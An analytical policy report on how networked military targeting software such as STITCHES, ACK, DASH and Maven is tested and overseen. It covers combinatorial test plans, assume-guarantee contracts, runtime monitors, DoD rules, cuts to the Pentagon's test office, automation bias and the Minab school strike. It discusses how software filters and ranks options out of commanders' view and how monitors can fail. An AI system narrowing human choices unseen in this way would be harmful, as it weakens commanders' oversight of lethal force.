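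Suppose also that the Pentagon wants 95% confidence that every chain works at least 99% of the time. A chain that works exactly 99% of the time succeeds in *n* trials in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A run of 299 successes is therefore good evidence that a chain works more than 99% of the time. Testing all 960 chains this way takes 287,040 trials, or almost 79 years at ten a day.

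Even a chain that works 99.9% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, and a single failure raises the number of trials the standard requires to 473.

Testers could instead run each of the 30 components 299 times, for a total of only 8,970 trials. If none fails, they can have the same 95% confidence in any one chain built from them, because running three components 299 times each gives their faults as many chances to appear as 299 runs of the whole chain would. But this assumes that components fail independently and that joining them creates no new faults, the assumption most in doubt in a kill web.

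Pairwise testing, a common method for software, looks for such faults by running every pair of components together at least once. Each trial uses one sensor and one weapon, so testers need at least 120 trials to cover the 120 sensor-weapon pairs. That number is also enough, because they can rotate the command posts so that each works with every sensor and every weapon.

| Test plan | Trials | What it can miss |
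|---|---|---|
| Every chain 299 times | 287,040 | Faults that involve more than one sensor, command post or weapon |
| Every component 299 times | 8,970 | Faults that arise only when components work together |
| Every pair once | 120 | Faults that need three components, and rare faults of any kind |

### Faults that appear only in combination

Suppose a radar's data can be four seconds old when sent, a command post adds three seconds, and a missile needs data less than six seconds old. The radar and missile work together with a faster command post, and the command post and missile work together with a faster radar. The combination of all three fails because the data can be seven seconds old when it reaches the missile. The 120 pairwise trials test only one in eight possible chains, so they could easily miss this one.

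Two sensors can also count one object twice. If two radars track the same cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second, and one radar's clock is a second slow, their tracks will appear 250 meters apart. A command post that merges only tracks less than 200 meters apart will show two missiles. The pairing software then assigns an interceptor to each, and the crew wastes one that it may need later.

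With either radar alone, the screen shows one missile. A test against a drone flying at 150 meters per second would not reveal the fault either, because the tracks would be only 150 meters apart and the software would merge them. Raising the merging limit to 500 meters fixes the double count, but the software would then also merge two real missiles flying 300 meters apart, and one of them may get no interceptor.

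None of the 960 chains contains this fault, because each has only one sensor. Allowing two sensors in a chain gives 45 × 8 × 12 = 4,320 more combinations, which would take almost 1.3 million trials to test separately.

### Contracts and proofs

Engineers can catch the delay fault without firing anything if they write a contract for each component. A contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. The radar guarantees data no more than four seconds old, the command post guarantees to add no more than three seconds, and the missile assumes data less than six seconds old. Software rejects the chain because the data could be seven seconds old when it reaches the missile.

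AGREE (Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment), a tool from Rockwell Collins, works this way. It uses a solver to check whether the components' guarantees together imply a requirement for the whole system. In the procedure Fortunato described for STITCHES, engineers run AGREE or a similar tool when they add a system to the field and transform graph. When they add links for a new combination, they recheck the graph incrementally instead of starting over. Fortunato gave no results from these checks.

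Thirty contracts can cover all 960 chains and the combinations with two radars. A proof holds for every case in the model, including those no tester would think of trying. But it covers only what is written in the contracts. If the radar takes five seconds in heavy rain, longer than its contract allows, or if the contracts omit clock accuracy, the software will approve a combination that fails. Testers still need trials to check whether each component meets its contract.

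Contracts are hardest to write for learned software. Nobody has a formula for what a missile launcher looks like in drone video, so engineers can't prove that a vision model will recognize one. They can still prove, for example, that a simple program checking the model's output never passes on an order against an unidentified track. This rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show that the model's other recommendations are good.

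### Monitors during the mission

STITCHES's execution monitors, which suppress messages that break a rule, can enforce a contract while the combination is running. According to Fortunato, the rules can cover a whole combination as well as single fields and messages. A monitor could stop any position more than six seconds old from reaching the missile, whichever radar and command post it came through, so nobody has to predict which of the 960 chains the commander will choose.

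The monitor guarantees only that data breaking the rule won't get through, and whether this is safe depends on the mission. If a crew is about to bomb a building, blocking old coordinates prevents a mistake but delays the strike. Blocking the only track of an enemy missile 20 seconds from a ship leaves the ship undefended. A monitor also works only if someone thought of the right rule and the message contains enough information to check it. It can read a time stamp but can't detect from the stamp alone that the clock was a second slow.

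### Simulation checked against live trials

Simulation makes it practical to run this many trials. The lower figure DARPA gives for SCEPTER's simulation speed is 10,000 times real time. At that speed, the 287,040 trials would take less than five hours if each engagement lasts ten minutes. The results are evidence about real equipment only to the extent that the simulator matches it.

Testers can measure that by picking chains at random and running them live. Suppose they try 59 chains and the simulator correctly predicts the delay and tracking error in all of them. They can then be 95% confident that it is right about at least 95% of the chains, though it may still be wrong about up to 48. They can't draw this conclusion if they choose the chains that are easiest to set up, or if the live trials leave out jamming and bad weather.

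Learned components add another difficulty because their reliability can depend heavily on the opponent, as it did in Huang and colleagues' air-combat simulations. A run of 299 successes against one simulated enemy therefore gives no assurance of 99% reliability against another.

### Approved lists and software updates

The Pentagon could also limit commanders to a short list of tested combinations, much as the Navy did with its over-the-horizon missile chains. Testing 20 chains would take 5,980 trials, which is expensive but possible, especially if simulation replaces most of them. Testers would also have to check the 380 switches from one chain to another, because switching was a weak point of early STITCHES.

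A short list of approved chains makes the force easier to stop. If the 20 approved chains use only four of the ten sensors, an enemy can disable all 20 by jamming those four. The other six sensors could still form 576 chains, but the commander would have to use an unapproved one or do nothing.

Updates can also make the evidence out of date. A new software version at one command post changes 120 chains, and repeating every trial for them would take 35,880 runs. If releases came every quarter, as they do for the Air Force's cloud-based air defense software, testers would never catch up. Continuous testing reduces the work by automatically rerunning old tests after each update and reserving live trials for what has changed. It can show that a function has stopped working, but it can't find a new fault that no test covers.

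It also assumes that developers know which functions an update affects. This is hard to determine when a command replaces one language model with another, as the Pentagon was preparing to do on its classified networks in September 2026. If all eight command posts use the same model, the replacement changes all 960 chains at once.

Each method is weak where another is stronger, so a sensible test program would combine them. Contracts can eliminate chains that cannot work, simulation can rank the rest, random live trials can check the simulator, and monitors can catch some of the problems the other methods miss. This combination would still provide less certainty than 299 successful trials of the exact chain in use.

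### What US rules require

The main policy on weapons with autonomous functions is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Besides its better-known terms on human judgment, it requires "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need.

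Together these steps must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts,
- keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input,
- and be robust enough to keep the likelihood and consequences of failures low.

Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the earlier wording was "ensure" and called the new phrase softer. The new phrase is also more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will work. But the directive sets no figure, such as 99% at 95% confidence. Instead, it has the Pentagon's head of research and engineering oversee how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

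The services must also test changes made after the initial operational test and watch for changes in a system's design or operating environment that call for more testing. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. They need new approval if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need," according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

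A new combination of unchanged systems is not on that list. Joining an approved radar to an approved weapon may therefore not require a new senior review, even though the combination can have faults that neither system has alone. The directive also exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a translator or a program that only recommends weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the AI-enabled kill chain itself as a weapon system. That would bring the combination under the testing rules, but officials would still have to decide which combinations they were approving.

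The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed in June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the 2023 version lacks specific testing protocols for AI. That version does assign the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to issue guidance on AI testing.

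For safety, the directive relies on Military Standard 882E. Engineers list the hazards, rate each by severity and probability, and reduce the risk until an official with the right authority accepts what remains. They also rate how much control the software has over each hazard, and more control requires more rigorous analysis and testing. A kill web complicates this rating because the same pairing program may advise a commander in one combination and send its output straight to a launcher in another.

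A separate instruction, DoDI 8500.01, covers cybersecurity. In practice, an official examines a system with a defined boundary and authorizes it to operate. Software that joins two systems during a mission creates a connection that may fall outside both systems' authorizations. Officials could approve the toolchain that generates translators instead of reviewing each one. Civil aviation regulators similarly accept less checking of code from a qualified generator. However, an error in an approved toolchain could end up in every translator it produces.

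### Changes at the Pentagon's test office

No single program manager is responsible for kill chains that cross the services, so DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, is well placed to examine them. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. DefenseScoop reported that the order allowed it 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) attributes the decision to an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions.

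GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) tracks the authorized civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
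| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Other counts of the staff before the cut range from 82 civilians (DefenseScoop) to 126 authorized civilian posts (a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office, 2026). By any of these counts, the office lost more than half of its civilians in June 2025, though it later regained some posts.

The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO's figures imply about 3.0 programs per civilian post before the staff cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January 2026. These averages do not measure the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO they had been assigned more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

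Programs on the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes, the middle tier of acquisition, get little of this oversight. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

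The public can also now see less of the office's work. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has put copies online. The information in this report about JLENS's problems identifying targets and the postponed assessment of ABMS's air defense software comes from DOT&E's public reports.

Amy Henninger, who became director in March 2026, favors combining developmental and operational testing and automating more of the work, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Nominee Favors DT/OT Integration and Increased Automation*. Developmental tests come earlier and help engineers find faults. Combining the two would suit a kill web, which may never have a final version to test, but it could weaken the tests' independence if the people who fix the software help decide whether it is ready.

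### Too slow or too weak

Pentagon leaders argue that the old process cannot keep up with threats such as drones. If an enemy changes its drones' radios every month and approving a jammer takes a year, the jammer will be out of date by the time it is approved. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Separate guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software," which took effect in September 2026, set procedures for developing software with AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*).

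GAO's auditors partly agree about the delays. In December 2025 they recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds, and use digital twins (computer models that follow a particular real system). The Pentagon accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of them.

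Those members also argued that the staff cuts endanger troops, citing GAO's June 2026 audit, in which test officers warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The officers have an interest in the size of their own office, and they were forecasting a risk, not counting faulty weapons, but they are the ones who know which tests they no longer have time to examine. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

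The case for speed is a convincing reason to change how the Pentagon tests, but it does not justify having so few independent testers. Testing early and often requires testers throughout a program's life. Automation can rerun thousands of old tests overnight, but someone outside the program still needs to judge whether the simulated enemy is realistic and whether the live trials were too easy.

The Senate committee's bill would write the senior review and testing criteria into law and assign DOT&E to check that the systems work against adaptive enemies. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Such records could be especially useful for kill webs. One crew that sees a missile appear twice on its screen may dismiss it as a glitch, but with three reports involving the same pair of radars, engineers would know where to look.

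## Which decisions are left to human commanders

In public accounts of ACK, the DASH tools and Maven, a person makes the final decision. But software now makes or shapes many of the earlier decisions in an attack. The table covers seven decisions across four pieces of software. "Undocumented" means that the answer is unclear from public accounts.

| Decision | STITCHES | ACK | DASH tools | Maven |
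|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Engineers, who specify the combination | Commander | Organizers, through a written commander's intent | Commanders |
| Values the targets | Not part of its job | Undocumented | Software interprets the commander's intent; weights undocumented | People and software; division undocumented |
| Generates options | Software finds translation paths | Software | Software | Software, alongside existing target lists |
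| Removes options | Software picks one path | Software; rules undocumented | Software ranks them; any cutoff undocumented | Software and human reviewers; software's rules undocumented |
| Selects one | A person or a separate program orders any switch | Commander | Battle manager | Operator |
| Authorizes force | Not part of its job | Battle managers, in the 2020 exercise | Nobody, because the battles were simulated | People, by official accounts |
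| Can stop it | Monitors block messages that break a rule; human override undocumented | The weapon's operator, by not accepting the task; later recall undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |

People set the goal and make the final decisions. Software does most of the work in between, which is the least publicly documented part of the process. DARPA did not say how many of the thousands of options ACK considered in the 2020 exercise reached the commander. If ACK started with 5,000 and showed five, the software would have rejected 4,995 options before the commander chose one.

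The Pentagon also seems to use Maven to help decide which targets matter most. Senior US officials said it relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officials have not explained who set the criteria for "top-priority."

### Filters, rankings, defaults and time

Suppose a commander wants to disable an enemy radar. One missile has an 80% chance of destroying it and another has a 75% chance, but either would land near a clinic. A jammer has a 65% chance of blinding the radar and would hurt nobody. If the software hides every option below 70%, the commander sees only the missiles. The commander can still choose between them, but whoever set the 70% limit has already ruled out the only option that wouldn't endanger the clinic.

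A ranking can have a similar effect even when the commander can see every option. If five of ten options are acceptable and a busy commander takes the first acceptable one on the list, the ranking determines which of the five is used.

A system's default determines what happens to a recommended attack when the operator doesn't act. Suppose software recommends 40 attacks an hour and an operator has time to examine ten. The other 30 wait if each attack needs approval, but up to 30 go ahead unexamined if each proceeds unless the operator objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriots ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

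A battle manager who is given a complete list of options may have time to review only some of them. Two DASH 2 tools each produced 6,000 solutions by the U.S. Department of War's count, which comes to about 300 per problem. If a battle manager needs ten seconds to judge each solution, reviewing the options for one problem takes 50 minutes, which is longer than the 45-minute practice runs. Reviewing all 6,000 takes 16 hours and 40 minutes.

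If reading each option takes ten seconds, a battle manager with two minutes to decide can read 12 of the 300 options, or 4%, and the ranking determines which 12. The ten seconds is an assumption, and a plan involving unfamiliar equipment would probably take longer to read.

Many of the 300 plans are probably variations on the same plan. Software could sort them into ten groups and show one example of each, which would take 100 seconds to read. That would help a great deal, but the software would determine which differences were too small to show. If two plans use the same bomber but only one sends it over a city, a program that groups plans by weapon might show just one of them.

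### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation even when other evidence should cast doubt on it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the software did not flag.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments during a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all knew that the instruments were reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly prompted students to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

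Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received correct advice throughout, and the others received deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. The difference measures the damage done by bad advice, but no group worked unaided, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

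In two 2024 studies that come closer to military decisions, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people playing drone operators to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, including decisions to kill. For illustration, someone who is right 70% of the time and gives in to two out of three random disagreements would end up right only about 57% of the time.

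In the other study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make a crew trust AI more without making the crew better at spotting errors.

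None of these people were battle managers, who train for years and are held accountable for their mistakes. Experience may make battle managers less likely to accept a faulty recommendation, but they also work under more pressure, and in the DASH experiments they worked with weapons they barely knew. The data that AFRL collected on the DASH 2 crews might show how battle managers compare, but the Air Force has not published how often those crews accepted a faulty recommendation.

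### When the best option belongs to another commander

An air battle manager can choose among the aircraft assigned to the mission but may have no authority over a jammer on the ground and, Ohlund told Henley, "doesn't have the authority to execute a space or cyber effect." The battle manager prepares the options, and the software is supposed to produce a "menu of decisions" for the commander who does have the authority.

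The best option depends partly on who must approve it. Suppose an enemy ship will leave port at 11:00. At 10:30 the software ranks a cyber tool first, with an 85% chance of keeping the ship there, and an airstrike second, with 70%. If the cyber commander needs 45 minutes to approve the request, approval will come after the ship has left. A battle manager who waits for it may also lose the chance to use the airstrike. To rank the options properly, the software must factor in approval times as well as flying times.

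A plan that combines several services' equipment may need approval from several commanders. If three commanders each independently approve 90% of plans, all three will approve only about 73%. Each approval adds a chance to catch a mistake, but the satellite commander may check only whether the satellite is free, and the cyber commander only whether the cyber tool is worth using up. Someone still has to judge the attack as a whole, and the public accounts of MASH don't say who would do that when no single commander controls every part.

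### Human command and machine control

Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Harrison Schramm argued for "human command and machine control" in *Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. Under this arrangement, a commander sets the strategy, tasks and limits. Software finds which units can be contacted and are able to help, then proposes courses of action. The commander picks one, and the software turns it into orders. This suits a battle with heavy jamming because commanders direct whichever units they can still contact.

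A small series of wargames compared this arrangement with a traditional one. The teams with a mosaic force could carry out more actions at once and present the enemy with a more complicated picture. The games are useful evidence about how a commander might fight if the software worked, but weak evidence that it would work, because the designers had to decide how good its options would be. The mosaic teams also had a different mix of forces, so the games can't separate the benefit of machine control from the benefit of having many small units.

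A harder problem for the proposal is that a commander can't write down everything that matters. Software instructed to stop a convoy from crossing a river by noon might propose destroying a bridge that the commander's own troops need the next day. The commander could reject that plan, but software that searches thousands of options may find others whose drawbacks are harder to see.

Supporters can reply that human staffs cause the same problem. Generals have always chosen from a few options that other people prepared, and most never see the ones the staff discarded. That is a good reply if the commander can question the software as they would a staff officer. For example, the commander could change the 70% limit if a log showed that the software dropped the jammer for falling below it, but not if the software only listed five options without explanation.

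### More thought or more targets

The services say software gives people more time for judgment by taking over routine work. Retired Gen. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Capt. Steven Mohan said DASH 2 had shown that the tools could help "without losing operator judgment." If a tool finds fuel levels and missile ranges in seconds, a battle manager can spend more time considering whether an attack is wise.

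Whether that happens depends on what commanders do with the time. The MASH team finished five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one, which left only about ten minutes for each, including any judgment it required. If the team had kept to one tasking an hour, it could have spent most of the saved time checking the plan.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people can work at once and staff can review fixed sites before a war. A 30-minute review of each target would take 500 person-hours, or about 63 people working one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets or how long they spent on each.

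Critics questioned whether human approval amounts to control at a September 16, 2026, hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as Oliverio reported. She argued that the person giving final approval may not have enough time, information or ability to challenge the software. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty warned that a faster kill chain makes it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

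US forces made terrible mistakes before they had these tools, which is one reply to the critics. Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strikes show that human procedures that look careful can fail badly. The critics' complaint still stands, because a tool that speeds up a flawed procedure can repeat its mistakes more often.

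Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that lawmakers should ask less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. Systems that rely on statistical inference can give very different answers after small changes in their inputs. These questions are more practical than arguing over the word "autonomous," although an audit after a strike cannot prevent deaths from that strike.

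The Pentagon could measure how often operators approve recommendations without properly checking them. Rejection rates alone would not show this, because an operator who approves 99% of recommendations may be careless or may have an excellent tool. During exercises, testers could secretly add 20 recommendations to attack schools and hospitals to 1,000 valid ones. If an operator approves 15 of the 20, the approval step provides little protection. Repeating the test with half as many recommendations per hour would show how much of the problem comes from time pressure.

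### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 contains the main US rule on human judgment. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

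The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that human judgment means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. A commander can exercise that judgment by setting the area and duration of an attack beforehand.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It remains semi-autonomous even if software finds targets, prioritizes them and shows them to the operator, as long as the operator still controls the selection. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how far software may narrow the options, so an operator who approves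 300 targets an hour is using the same category of weapon as one who studies three.

These terms still applied in early December 2026, when the directive's update was overdue. Just Security argued that the update should clarify definitions rather than completely rewrite the directive, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 would write into law the duty to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment." According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require the Pentagon to design and use such systems so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. A law is harder to change than a directive, but this one would keep the word "appropriate," so it would remain largely unclear how much human judgment is required.

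One report suggests that practice may already be moving further toward supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a SoftwareSeni company blog post, relays a June 2026 Bloomberg story about targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April. According to the post, the doctrine lets AI initiate actions while a commander monitors them and can veto them. If so, AI would by default proceed unless someone objected, rather than wait for approval. The Pentagon has not released the doctrine, so it is unclear which actions it covers.

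### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher, the highest being at least 175. According to The Washington Post (2026), a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data.

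Much less is certain about what AI contributed.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| US forces used AI tools in the campaign | Central Command | Confirmed |
| The targeting data was out of date | Officials and others describing the preliminary inquiry | Widely reported, no published findings |
| Maven recommended the school site for attack | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Alleged |
| Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Alleged |
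| A person made the final decision | Retired Gen. David Petraeus, who called it a belief | Likely, unconfirmed |
| AI looked at the school and mistook it for a military building | Early speculation | No public evidence |

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's claims come from people involved in the internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Work on the proposed target list took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

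*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school. Human reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something looked wrong, they could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

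The two accounts are compatible. Analysts may have left the wrong label in the records, and Maven may have repeated it in a recommendation that staff took as further evidence for the target. That would be a serious form of automation bias, because the software would have had no new evidence about the building. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgments, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence.

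Albergotti also argues that AI probably would not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible for a tool that searches the web or compares images, but software that reads only the target database would have found the same wrong label.

A Los Angeles Times report, as described by The Decoder, suggests that the military already had the information it needed. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the systems did not exchange data. If that is right, the failure began with a lack of interoperability, and connecting two databases might have helped more than a better recommendation program.

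Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, whatever software was involved. Military commanders remain responsible for checking the information they act on, even when Maven makes a recommendation.

The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike, which could settle AI's role in it, seem not to have been published by early December. In July, Democratic senators demanded their release within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Maven's logs, if the Pentagon kept them, could show whether the software recommended the site, who approved it and how long that person spent looking at it.
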